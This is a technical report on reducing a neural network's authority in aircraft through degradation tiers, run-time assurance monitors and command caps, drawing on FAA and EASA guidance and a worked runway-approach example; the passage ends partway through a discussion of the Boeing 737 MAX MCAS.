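# Reducing a neural network's authority in flight: degradation tiers, advisory modes and return to conventional systems

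## Neural networks in aircraft systems and the authority they are given

A neural network is a mathematical function that uses thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as a position. Engineers use a training procedure to adjust the weights until the outputs match a large collection of examples, rather than writing the network's rules by hand.

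Aircraft and avionics companies want neural networks for jobs that conventional software does badly or slowly, such as seeing in poor visibility or predicting an efficient flight path, according to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, a comparison of American and European practice by industry engineers Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer. A network that works well at the start of a flight may become unreliable later. The aircraft then needs a way to reduce the network's authority, meaning how far its output can affect the aircraft without a person or another system approving it.

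A designer can reduce a neural network's authority in steps by defining tiers. Each tier is an operating state that specifies the network's authority, the functions that remain and the conditions for entering and leaving it. With full authority, the aircraft uses the network's output directly, within its ordinary protections. With limited authority, the network still affects control, but other software caps, slows, blends or filters its commands. In the advisory-only tier, the network informs the crew but cannot command the aircraft. The next step is reversion, which transfers the function to the pilot or to a conventional system, meaning one that has no learned components and was developed under established aviation standards.

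A designer has to assemble tiers of this kind from flight-control practice, research on run-time monitoring, general certification rules and draft guidance on AI. Neither the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) AI roadmap nor the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) public summaries of its AI proposals set out standard ones.

### Perception, guidance and control

The harm an error does depends on where the network sits in the aircraft. Take an airliner with a forward camera and a network that assists its approach to a runway. All figures for this aircraft, here and later, are illustrative. It flies at 70 metres per second down a 3-degree path, descending about 3.7 metres each second, towards a runway 45 metres wide. Its conventional system is an autopilot that can follow a radio beam down to a height of 60 metres and fly a go-around, the climb away from an abandoned landing.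 Suppose the network's output is wrong for two seconds.

In a perception role, the network estimates something about the world and conventional software acts on the estimate. If the network places the aircraft 15 metres left of the centreline when it is actually on the centreline, the autopilot banks gently to the right, at perhaps 5 degrees. In two seconds, this moves the aircraft less than 2 metres sideways. Other software can also compare the estimate with the radio beam and the inertial sensors. A lasting error is much worse, because the autopilot would fly a smooth, stable approach to a line 15 metres off centre. If the outer wheels are 4 metres from the middle of the fuselage, those nearest the runway's edge would touch down 3.5 metres from it.

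A network in a guidance role selects a path or a manoeuvre for conventional controls to follow. Two seconds of bad output may do no harm if the path is only slightly off and the next output corrects it, but they may determine the outcome of a landing if they include the moment when the aircraft must either continue or go around. The best-documented certification project is in guidance. Collins Aerospace replaced a computationally heavy algorithm with a compact neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the company chose this function because it was advisory and of low criticality. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes a related case, the collision-avoidance system ACAS X, whose weighted risk models came from machine learning, though not necessarily from a neural network.

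In a control role, the network produces commands for the elevators, ailerons and rudder, or adds to commands from another source. An error in its output therefore affects the aircraft's motion almost directly. A nose-down command of 3 degrees per second, held for two seconds, lowers the nose by 6 degrees. Once the flight path has dropped by the same angle, the aircraft is sinking at about 11 metres per second, and from a height of 30 metres it reaches the ground in under three seconds instead of eight. The FAA accepts in its roadmap that AI "may have a degree of control authority over specific flight functions", while holding the designer and the maintainer accountable for the result.

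### How a network fails while its hardware works

In all three cases, every sensor, wire and processor could be working perfectly. Conventional certification relies on engineers deriving detailed requirements from general ones and tracing each piece of the design back to them. The FAA explains that training breaks this chain, because a network may consist of thousands of weights doing simple arithmetic, none of which can be traced to a requirement. Engineers who list a component's possible failures and their effects may therefore be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour in advance. Ordinary software testing is also less helpful. One standard measure is the share of the code that the tests exercise, but Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every neuron responds to some degree to every input, so a single test case can score 100%.

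A neural network that is working correctly can still give a wrong answer when its input is unlike its training data. Developers therefore declare an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions they designed the learned component for. For the landing camera, it might cover daylight, visibility above 5 kilometres, standard runway markings and no snow. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA calls a model's output inside the ODD its intended behaviour and its output outside the ODD unintended behaviour. Unintended behaviour can look the same as intended behaviour. If the camera sees a runway under fresh snow, the network still produces a position in the same format and at the same rate.

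A duplicate pump or processor protects against the failure of the first, but a second copy of a neural network does not protect against the network's errors. A trained network responds consistently to similar inputs, so two computers with the same weights and the same picture will produce the same wrong position.

The FAA also separates "learned" AI, whose weights stay fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing as it operates, and it gives the second a lower priority because assuring it is still a research problem. If a network with fixed weights degrades in flight, something upstream of it has changed, such as the light, the scene or the cleanliness of the lens. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, lists operating context, data quality, cyber threats and model updates among the changes that AI systems may be sensitive to. Even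 inside the ODD, a model has some expected rate of error.

### The run-time assurance loop

If testing before flight cannot rule out such errors, the aircraft can carry something that catches them in flight. Run-time assurance is an architecture in which trusted monitors limit or replace an untrusted function while it operates. The standard account comes from Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, and for a neural network it works like this:

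1. The network reads its inputs and produces a desired command, u_des.
2. A monitor examines that command together with the aircraft's state x, which includes its position, speed and attitude.
3. If the command is safe, a switch passes it through unchanged. If it is not, the switch passes a command from the conventional system, or a filter alters the network's command just enough to make it safe.
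4. The resulting command, u_act, goes to the aircraft, and the cycle starts again.

The aim is to keep the command sent to the aircraft, u_act, as close as safety permits to the command the untrusted controller requests, u_des. This method does not depend on how the network works internally, and the untrusted controller can also be a person. In May 2016, for example, a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

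Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, the states that break no rule at this instant, from the safe set, the states from which the aircraft can keep obeying the rules for all future time. For example, two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart may be slightly farther apart than that but closing too fast to avoid breaking the limit.

The airliner with the nose-down command is another example. It is at 30 metres, sinking at 11 metres per second. Suppose the conventional system takes one second to respond and then pulls up with 0.3 g of upward acceleration. The aircraft loses 11 metres during the delay and, by the formula v²/2a, another 21 during the pull-up. It therefore needs 32 metres to stop descending, 2 more than it has. A monitor that checked only whether the aircraft was above the ground would not have detected the problem.

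Run-time assurance is weaker when the network is used for perception. The basic loop assumes that the state x is known, but when the network estimates the aircraft's position, part of x is uncertain. The monitor then needs another source of position, such as the radio beam, and the protection is only as good as that source. The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic and asks why the secondary system should not be the primary one if it can guarantee safe performance. The usual answer is that the backup is safe but less capable. Given enough height, the airliner's autopilot can always climb away from a runway with no radio beam, but it cannot land there.

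### Why cutting the network off at once can be dangerous

Disconnecting the network immediately may not be the safest response to doubts about it, because a state that is safe under the network's control may not be safe under its replacement's. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the existence, size and shape of the safe set all depend on the controller.

On a normal approach, with the same one-second delay and the same 0.3 g, the conventional system needs about 6 metres of height to stop the descent and begin a go-around. If the network is cut off at 20 metres, the aircraft can climb away, but at 4 metres it hits the runway during the attempt. If a pilot takes over instead and needs four seconds to understand what has happened, the height required rises to about 17 metres. EASA warns in its conference paper that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks for a workable human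 role that includes alerting, override and recovery.

A second problem arises at the moment of transfer. A network in a control role may be holding a steady correction against a crosswind. If that correction vanishes from one computing cycle to the next, the aircraft lurches. This disturbance in its motion or control forces is called a transient. A false alarm, in which the monitor trips although the network was fit for its current tier, causes the same disturbance for no benefit.

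None of this justifies leaving a faulty network in command. In the 11-metres-per-second descent, the aircraft loses more than a metre of height for every tenth of a second before the switch. The case for intermediate tiers is strongest when the network's reliability is in doubt and the aircraft still has time, and weakest when a control-surface command is already causing harm. This argument is based on flight dynamics and timing, not on a record of accidents involving neural networks.

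### Severity and probability

The protection a system needs depends on the worst credible outcome of its failure. For certification, regulators sort failure conditions (the effects of failures on the aircraft and the people in it) into five categories. The FAA's roadmap links these to five design assurance levels, which set how rigorously a developer must build and check a component. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B and EASA's counterpart, AMC 25.1309, give each category an average probability per flight hour, stated as an order of magnitude.

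| Severity | Effect | Probability per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Safety unaffected | No limit | E |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or significantly more work; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin; overloaded crew; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
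| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

Hobbs and colleagues quote a figure of one in a billion flight hours, which is what regulators mean by "extremely improbable". The FAA's *N 8110.120* refers to a rule of 27 August 2024 that standardised the criteria for such assessments across the systems of large transport aeroplanes, including flight controls.

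No manufacturer can show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by flying the network and counting errors. The argument has to come from the architecture, and how reliable the network's protection must be depends heavily on the network's authority. Suppose the landing network makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 flight hours. If an uncaught error would be catastrophic, the monitor and the conventional system together must handle all but one in 100,000 such errors. If the worst outcome is major, because the crew can see the runway and the network only advises them, the protection can fail one time in ten. Both calculations assume that the protection fails independently of the network, which is not true if the monitor relies on the same dirty lens.

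It is not yet clear whether regulators will accept this arithmetic. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as a near-term route to certification because the primary controller then need not meet traditional safety standards, though they still expect some confidence in it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a more cautious position from EASA, which will at first accept no learned component at levels A or B and will not lower a component's assurance level just because it is part of a larger system. That position leaves open how much credit a well-proven monitor would earn. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year American project, assessed run-time assurance among other techniques and still called for new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

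### Where the rules stand

Europe is writing general requirements first. EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The notice covers what EASA calls Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works alongside them under human oversight. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2026) quotes EASA as saying that the notice prepares for "AI-based assistance and AI-human teaming".

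The proposal is not yet law. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that comments had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) reported that this second proposal was planned for 2026.

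Alongside the rulemaking, EASA issues guidance in the form of concept papers. On 3 June 2026 it released Proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), this version adds symbolic AI and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward. It also extends to Level 3, or advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. This matters for reversion because an aircraft with nobody on board has no pilot in the cockpit to take over a function. Concept papers can influence designs before any rule exists. EASA noted in its AI Roadmap 2.0 that certification projects were already applying the first two papers through special conditions, which are requirements for a particular design.

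The FAA has instead started from individual projects. It expects its existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failure acceptable, to be adequate for learned AI, but it does not expect the same of its software and hardware guidance. For now it settles the gaps with each applicant in a document called an issue paper, beginning with functions whose failure would be minor. The Collins altitude network went through this process at level D. The resulting paper records what evidence the FAA agreed to accept, and the FAA gave no relief for the network being a small part of a larger piece of software.

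The 2024 roadmap scheduled a draft policy statement on AI for the end of that year and papers on specific uses for early 2026, but set no date for any advisory circular. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's page *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts on any subject, so it is unclear from the page whether the FAA has finished those papers or is running late. For highly critical learned systems, the roadmap estimated that methods common to the FAA and other authorities might be possible in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029.

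## Defining the tiers and what each one permits

A designer has to write a separate set of tiers for each function that uses a neural network. The procedure below combines existing practice and guidance, but no regulator has published it.

1. List every function that depends on the network, including the indirect ones. A single position estimate may feed the autopilot, a cockpit display and the software that warns of an unstable approach.
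2. For each tier, state the network's authority over each axis of the aircraft's motion: the largest command, the fastest rate of change and the phase of flight in which the authority applies.
3. State the minimum performance that keeps the network in the tier, and the worst credible hazard if performance falls below it and no monitor trips.
4. State the crew's task, the conditions for entering and leaving the tier, and whether the crew, the software or both may order the change.
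5. Assume that the aircraft enters the tier at the worst possible moment and stays there until it lands. If that is unsafe, the tier can only be a brief stop on the way to another one.

The last step matters because the network may not get its camera back, and the aircraft still has to land after a go-around. An airliner bound for a runway with no radio beam therefore needs either enough fuel to reach a runway that has one or weather clear enough for the pilot to land by eye.

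In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, EASA asks applicants for a similar description of how the system will operate in normal and degraded modes. Its scheme divides the work into tasks, each of which can belong to either the person or the AI system, but not to both at once.

### Fly-by-wire control laws

Airliners already reduce their computers' authority in steps when systems fail. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's input into movement of the control surfaces, following rules called control laws. Airbus aircraft from the A320 to the A380 have a normal, an alternate and a direct law, with a mechanical backup below them. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws*, the aircraft can drop to a lower law when a flight control computer fails, when a unit that supplies air and inertial data fails, or when several systems fail together, such as two engines or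 two hydraulic systems.

In normal law, the computers keep the aircraft within limits of pitch, bank and load whatever the pilot does with the stick. Alternate law removes some of those protections. In direct law, the stick moves the control surfaces directly, and the magazine Airways reports that the autopilot disconnects and the pilots have to trim the aircraft by hand. After a total loss of power, the mechanical backup is only for holding the aircraft's attitude while the crew resets the systems.

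The Boeing 777 has normal, secondary and direct modes. In normal mode, its three primary flight computers check the pilot's inputs against other data and add protection against stalling, overspeed and excessive bank. Secondary mode takes over when the computers can no longer support those functions, and direct mode bypasses the computers. A pilot writing about the later 787 in Air Facts says that most or all of the protections disappear in the lower modes, along with the autopilot, and that the crew can select direct mode themselves. Boeing's protections differ in kind from Airbus's, and Airways sums up the Boeing approach as "command, don't constrain". The equivalent choice for a network is whether the pilot can override its commands while it is connected or must disconnect it first.

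Control laws are a good model for deciding what to take away. Each lower law needs less computation and data than the one above it, so it usually still works after a fault disables the higher law. A network's limited-authority tier lacks this advantage because it needs the camera and the network, plus the software that limits the commands and whatever reference that software uses. This tier protects the aircraft from a wrong output better than full authority does, but it has more parts that can fail.

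Airliner control laws are a poor model for deciding when to reduce a network's authority. A failed computer usually stops sending data or disagrees with its duplicates, whereas a network given images of a snow-covered runway keeps sending plausible positions. Even with clear triggers, crews have lost control of airliners after a change of control law.

### How often an aircraft may enter a tier

The US military specification MIL-F-8785 limits how often an aircraft may be in a degraded state, which control laws do not. It grades flying qualities, meaning how easily and precisely a pilot can fly the aircraft, from Level 1, the best, to Level 3, at which the pilot can still control it but with great effort or poor results. *Advanced Control Technology and Airworthiness Flying Qualities Requirements*, a NASA review by Snyder, sets out the figures in the B version. The later C version kept the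 three levels.

With everything working, the aircraft must provide Level 1 inside its operational flight envelope (the range of speeds, heights and loads that its missions need) and at least Level 2 in a wider service envelope. Failures must reduce it to Level 3 on fewer than one flight in 10,000 in the operational envelope, and fewer than one in 100 in the service envelope. To show compliance, the manufacturer lists the failures that affect handling, calculates the probability of each over the longest expected flight, determines which level the aircraft would still provide after each one, and adds up the probabilities.

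The same calculation applies to tiers. Suppose, for illustration, that the landing network drops to a lower tier on one approach in 200. If flying in that tier were as hard as Level 3, the aircraft would be there 50 times as often as allowed. Either the tier has to be easier to fly or the network has to degrade less often. In a 1970 proposal that Snyder quotes, an American industry group stated the general principle that the restriction a failure places on the rest of the flight should be "inversely related to the probability of failure", which means that a tier crews encounter every week should barely change the flight.

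The one difficulty in applying this method to a learned function is estimating the probability. Engineers can estimate how often a hydraulic pump fails from the records of many pumps. But a network degrades when conditions do, so one that degrades on an average of one approach in 200 might do so on one in 2,000 in summer and one in ten at a northern airport in January. Snyder notes that the specification places each failure at the point in the flight envelope where its effect on handling is worst, however unlikely the aircraft is to be there. A designer can likewise assume that the network degrades in the worst month, at the worst airport and at the lowest height where it has authority.

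### How well the aircraft must handle in the tier

Civil regulators have their own version of the idea. The FAA's *AC 25-7D* (2018), a guide to flight-testing large aeroplanes, contains a handling-qualities rating method for aircraft with electronic flight controls, because many of the older stability requirements do not suit them. Test pilots fly set tasks, such as a precise touchdown after starting the approach off to one side, and give one of three ratings:

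- Satisfactory: the pilot meets the full performance criteria with routine effort.
- Adequate: the aircraft is fit for continued safe flight and landing, but the pilot has to work harder or accept a specified lower performance.
- Controllable: the aircraft is not fit for continued safe flight and landing, but the pilot can bring it back to a safe condition or reconfigure it so that it handles at least adequately.

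The minimum rating depends on the turbulence and on how likely the aircraft is to have that failure in that part of its flight envelope. In the normal part of the envelope, where routine flying takes place, the minimums are:

| Probability of the failure and flight condition together | Light turbulence | Moderate turbulence | Severe turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 in 100,000 | Satisfactory | Adequate | Controllable |
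| From 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in a billion | Adequate | Controllable | Controllable |

At one approach in 200, every lower tier of the landing network falls in the upper row, so the aircraft must handle as well in light turbulence after the network loses authority as it did before. The definition of Controllable also serves as a test for the fifth step of the procedure. The crew can pass through a tier rated Controllable on the way to a better one, but the aircraft cannot stay in it to landing. Military Level 3 is only roughly equivalent to Controllable because, as Snyder points out, it still requires adequate performance for a landing task.

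The FAA multiplies the probabilities for the failure, the flight envelope and the turbulence, and examines combinations whose product is at least one in a billion. For a camera network, this multiplication can be badly wrong. Suppose heavy rain blinds the camera on one approach in 1,000, severe turbulence has a probability of one in 100,000, and the aircraft leaves its normal speed range one time in 1,000. The product is one in 100 billion, so the case would not be examined. But if a single thunderstorm causes all three, the true probability could be close to one in 100,000.

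The FAA makes this kind of correction for the flight envelope. The escape procedure in severe windshear is to pull the nose up towards the stall limit, so the probability of being near that limit is 1 rather than one in 1,000. A designer using the method for a learned function has to correct the failure probability in the same way. The guide treats that probability mainly as a matter of equipment reliability.

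A more basic gap is that handling ratings measure how the aircraft responds to the pilot, not whether it is going to the right place. An autopilot flying a smooth, stable approach to a line 15 metres left of the runway centre could earn a rating of Satisfactory. The tier definition therefore needs a separate requirement for the network's accuracy. Recent revisions to the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes* (AC 25-7D) do not fill this gap. Change 1 dealt with stalls near the ground and with wind limits, and the draft of Change 2 concerns vibration.

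### Why a lower tier does not need less assurance

Under EASA's classification of AI systems, a network reduced to giving advice still needs the evidence that a network in control would need.

EASA classifies AI systems by the most they can do. A Level 1A system helps a person gather or analyse information, and a Level 1B system helps the person choose between options. A Level 2A system can decide and act automatically while the person monitors it and can override every action. A Level 2B system takes over some decisions and can change in real time how it and the person divide tasks. A Level 3A system decides and acts under the supervision of a person who steps in when alerted, and a Level 3B system has no person involved. These levels are unrelated to the military levels of flying qualities, where a higher number means the aircraft handles worse.

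EASA also specifies the end user's authority at each level, meaning the user's ability to make decisions without the system's approval. The user has full authority up to Level 2A, partial authority at Level 2B and limited authority at Level 3A. The full-authority and limited-authority tiers describe the network's authority instead, so the user and the network can both have full authority at the same time. For example, if the network steers the aircraft and the pilot can check and override everything it does, the network is in its full-authority tier and the pilot has full authority in EASA's sense.

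A system's AI level never changes in flight. EASA sets it at the highest level the system reaches with its full capability. EASA contrasts this with levels of automation, which can change between phases of flight or in a degraded mode. The AI level helps determine which of EASA's objectives the developer has to meet.

This report treats the landing network as Level 2A, because EASA warns against dividing a system into small functions when classifying it and tells applicants who are in doubt to assume the higher level. An applicant might still argue for Level 1, since the network only estimates a position and a conventional autopilot does the steering. When a monitor restricts the network to advisory-only, the network does the work of a Level 1 system but remains Level 2A. That is reasonable, because the display relies on the same weights that were guiding the aircraft a minute earlier, and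 because a network that degrades without tripping the monitor keeps its authority.

The rule means that high tiers require a lot of assurance work. If crews use full authority on one approach in 50, the developer still has to assure the network for full authority on all of them. To avoid this, the developer has to build an aircraft in which the network's output can never reach the autopilot. EASA's proposed Issue 03 may change the details of the classification.

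### Four tiers for the landing network

The airliner in the running example descends at 70 × tan 3°, or 3.67 metres per second. It is about 41 seconds from the ground at a height of 150 metres, 16 seconds at 60 metres and 8 seconds at 30 metres. The runway has a radio beam, and the network may take part from 150 metres down to 30, where the pilot takes over and lands by hand. The monitor compares the network's estimate with a position calculated from the beam and the inertial sensors. All the limits in this table are illustrative.

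| | Full authority | Limited authority | Advisory-only | Conventional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's role | Autopilot steers by the network's position | Autopilot follows the beam; the network can shift the line it follows | Network marks the runway on a display | None |
| Sideways authority | Bank up to 15°, changing by up to 5° per second | Shift of up to 5 m, at up to 0.5 m per second | None | None |
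| Vertical authority | Changes of up to 1.5 m per second in the rate of descent | None | None | None |
| Heights | 150 to 30 m | 150 to 60 m | 150 to 30 m | 150 to 60 m |
| Largest disagreement allowed with the monitor's position | 3 m | 6 m | 10 m | Not applicable |
| Worst credible hazard | Steady approach to the wrong line | Aircraft up to 5 m off the beam's line | Pilot follows a misplaced marker | Failure of the beam or autopilot |
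| Crew's task | Monitor, then take over by 30 m | Monitor, then land by hand from 60 m | Monitor the beam approach, then land by hand from 60 m using the marker as a cross-check | The same, without the marker |
| If the network is lost | Above 60 m, follow the beam; below 60 m, land by hand with the runway in sight, otherwise go around | Remove the shift and follow the beam | Remove the marker and continue | No change |

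The network enters full authority when the crew arms it above 150 metres, provided the aircraft is inside the operational design domain and the positions agree. Below 150 metres, the network can drop to a lower tier but can't move to a higher one. At 60 metres, an aircraft in any tier but full authority goes around unless the pilot can see the runway.

Loss of the network therefore forces a go-around only when the aircraft is between 60 and 30 metres, under full authority, and the pilot cannot see the runway. The aircraft crosses this band in about eight seconds. With its one-second delay, the autopilot needs about 6 metres of height to begin climbing, so it has at least 24 metres to spare. But at a runway with no beam, the limited tier has no line to shift and the conventional system has no path to follow, so losing the network at any height means landing by eye or going around.

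The fifth step, staying in the tier until landing, gives reassuring results for limited authority. If the network has pushed the aircraft the full 5 metres off the centreline by a height of 60 metres, the outer wheels would still touch down 13.5 metres inside the runway's edge. If the pilot needs four seconds to take over, 12 seconds remain before touchdown, and returning to the centreline in that time requires less than 1 degree of bank.

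Full authority leaves less margin. If the network has an undetected sideways error of 15 metres and the pilot discovers it at a height of 30 metres, a four-second delay leaves four seconds before touchdown. Correcting the error in that time would take about 21 degrees of bank one way and then the other, at a height of 15 metres or less. The pilot has to go around instead, and 30 metres is enough because a go-around needs about 17 metres of height, including the delay. The height at which the network's authority ends is therefore as important a limit as the bank angle. A designer who let the network steer to touchdown in fog would lose this protection. The worst outcome would then be catastrophic, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at the assurance level required for that.

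The calculation also shows a weakness in the design. Below 60 metres the beam is unusable, so the monitor has to use the inertial sensors to carry the last good position forward for eight seconds. The sensors drift little in that time, but any error in the position at 60 metres will still be there at 30 metres.

All four columns rely on a pilot who can take over. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), in *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, observe that avionics assurance currently depends on authority passing predictably from the automated function to a person. Their study, for NASA, concerns aircraft with fewer pilots, where other automation would have to do part of what that person does now. With one pilot, who might be busy or unwell, landing by hand from 60 metres would no longer be a safe lowest tier, and the conventional system would need to be able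 to land the aircraft itself.

### How many tiers are worth having

Each extra tier adds more transitions than the one before it. With *n* tiers, the aircraft can move from any tier to any other, which gives *n*(*n* − 1) directed transitions, or 6 for three tiers, 12 for four and 20 for five. Going from full authority to advisory-only and coming back need separate verification. If a test team checks every transition at each combination of three heights and three levels of turbulence, four tiers require 108 cases and five require 180.

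Forbidding a transition takes less work than testing it. The landing network cannot regain authority below 150 metres, so only the 6 downward transitions remain on that part of the approach. Above that height, the designer could allow the network to move up one tier at a time, which adds 3 transitions.

A tier is worth including if it reduces the hazard compared with the tier above, keeps something useful that the tier below would lose, and lasts long enough to matter. The monitor must also be able to detect when the aircraft should be in it. The limited tier in the example is hard to justify by these criteria. The aircraft takes about 25 seconds to descend from 150 metres to 60, and in that time the network can contribute only a sideways correction that a pilot could make with a degree of bank. A designer could reasonably delete the tier, which would cut the number of transitions from 12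 to 6. Limited authority is easier to justify in cruise, where the aircraft might spend hours in the tier, or at an airport whose beam is known to be slightly out of line.

Airbus and Boeing each chose three electronic modes, and the military specification and the FAA each use three grades. This suggests that crews and test programmes can handle about three tiers, though none of these schemes was designed for a learned function.

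### Failures that should skip tiers

Stepping down one tier at a time suits a gradual loss of accuracy, such as haze building up or the sun moving into the camera's view, but it is the wrong response when a failure has already disabled the next tier. In the example, the camera feeds all three tiers that use the network, so if the lens were blocked, stepping down from full to limited authority would leave the aircraft relying on the same bad images.

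| Failure | Tiers it disables | What the aircraft should do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera blocked or dead | Full, limited and advisory-only | Go straight to the conventional system |
| Network position jumps 40 m in one computing cycle | Full, limited and advisory-only | Go straight to the conventional system |
| Monitor fails | Full, limited and advisory-only, because nothing checks the network | Go straight to the conventional system |
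| Radio beam fails | All four | Pilot lands by hand with the runway in sight; otherwise go around |
| All inertial sensors fail | All four, and the autopilot | Pilot flies by hand |

If the radio beam fails, the aircraft has to give up every tier, even if the network is working perfectly. The monitor uses the beam to check the network, the limited tier uses it as the line to shift, and the conventional system uses it as the path to follow. This failure is easy to overlook because the beam is well proven and the network does not use it to find the runway.

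A designer can find such cases by working backwards from hazardous outcomes. Snyder reports that when engineers certified automatic landing on the DC-10 and the L-1011, analysing every combination of failures in every order looked almost impossible. The analysis became manageable once they had defined which outcomes were hazardous and traced them back to the faults that could produce them. They eliminated every fault that was hazardous by itself, and showed that no hazardous combination had a probability above one in a billion per landing.

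For the landing network, one such outcome is an aircraft below 60 metres with no valid guidance, no view of the runway and no ability to climb away. Engineers can work backwards from that outcome to find anything the camera, the beam receiver and the autopilot share, which may be as simple as a power supply. Snyder describes this kind of check on ordinary duplicated systems, where engineers make sure that the two electrical systems do not both run through the same bundle of wires, or beneath the galleys and toilets.

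## Limiting what the network can command

The limited-authority tier depends on conventional software that caps, slows, blends or filters the network's commands. A cap needs little information about the aircraft. A filter can allow the network more freedom, but it needs a model of how the aircraft moves and fails when that model is wrong. Designers can use the same methods with looser settings in the full-authority tier.

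### Fixed caps

A cap replaces any command beyond a set size with the largest permitted one. If the network requests u_network and the cap is c, the aircraft receives:

u = max(−c, min(c, u_network))

A cap of 0.5 metres per second reduces a request to descend 2 metres per second faster to 0.5, and leaves a request for 0.3 unchanged. Hobbs and colleagues call this hard clamping. A smooth alternative such as c·tanh(u_network/c) has no corner at the limit, but it also weakens commands within the limit. A request exactly equal to the cap is reduced to 76% of the cap.

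The cap guarantees that the command stays within set limits, but the aircraft's response can still slightly exceed them. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes flights of a modified F-16 in which software kept the commanded load factor (the g-force on the aircraft) between 0.2 and 4 g while the pilot pulled hard on the stick. The command stayed inside the limits, but the measured load factor overshot them by fractions of a g because the real actuators behaved in a more complicated way than the simple lag in the software's model. Setting the cap slightly inside the true limit would allow for this overshoot.

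### Calculating the cap

Suppose the landing network wrongly changes the rate of descent, and the monitor needs four seconds to detect the error and remove the change. If the change is capped at 0.5 metres per second, the aircraft will be at most 2 metres above or below its path by then, whereas a cap of 2 metres per second could leave it 8 metres off.

A designer works in the other direction, from the height error the aircraft can tolerate to the cap. Let D be the largest tolerable error, T the time until the wrong command is removed, a the acceleration with which the aircraft returns to its normal rate of descent, and e the uncertainty in its measured height. The cap c must satisfy:

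c·T + c²/(2a) + e ≤ D

The first term is the error that builds up before the monitor acts, and the second is the error added while the aircraft's vertical speed returns to normal. For illustration, take D = 3 metres, T = 4 seconds, a = 0.5 metres per second squared and e = 0.75 metres. A cap of 0.5 metres per second gives 2 + 0.25 + 0.75 = 3 metres, the most that D allows. The cap could rise to 0.8 metres per second if the monitor took only two seconds to act, but would have to fall to 0.27 if it took eight.

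The tolerable error also depends on height. The pilot takes over at 30 metres and may need four seconds to react. Suppose the network's extra descent is still in effect at that height, and the aircraft keeps descending at that rate until the pilot pulls up with 0.3 g.

| Cap on extra descent (m/s) | Height error after 4 s (m) | Height needed to go around (m) | Height to spare from 30 m (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
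| 0 | 0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 19.6 | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 25.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 28.1 | 1.9 |

The full-authority tier allows 1.5 metres per second, which is comfortable at 150 metres but leaves less than 5 metres to spare at 30 metres. A designer could keep that cap above 60 metres and reduce it to 0.5 metres per second by the time the aircraft reaches 30 metres.

All of this assumes that the monitor detects the error. In the full-authority tier, it tolerates a disagreement of 3 metres, so an error of 2.5 metres could last for the whole approach. The autopilot would eventually move the aircraft the full 2.5 metres, however low the cap on vertical speed. Total displacement therefore needs a cap as well as speed. The limited-authority tier caps sideways movement at 0.5 metres per second and 5 metres in total.

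### Repeated activation on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX had a limit on how far each activation could move the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface at the tail, but no effective limit on the total movement. MCAS was conventional software, not a neural network. It moved the stabiliser to lower the nose when a sensor measured a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). False readings from one such sensor on each aircraft activated MCAS before the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019.

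Boeing had increased MCAS's authority during development. The Indonesian investigators found that the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees of stabiliser movement, according to a Seattle Times story reproduced in the forum thread *MAX's Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*. Bellamy (2019) quotes the same investigation as finding that Boeing also extended MCAS to lower Mach numbers.

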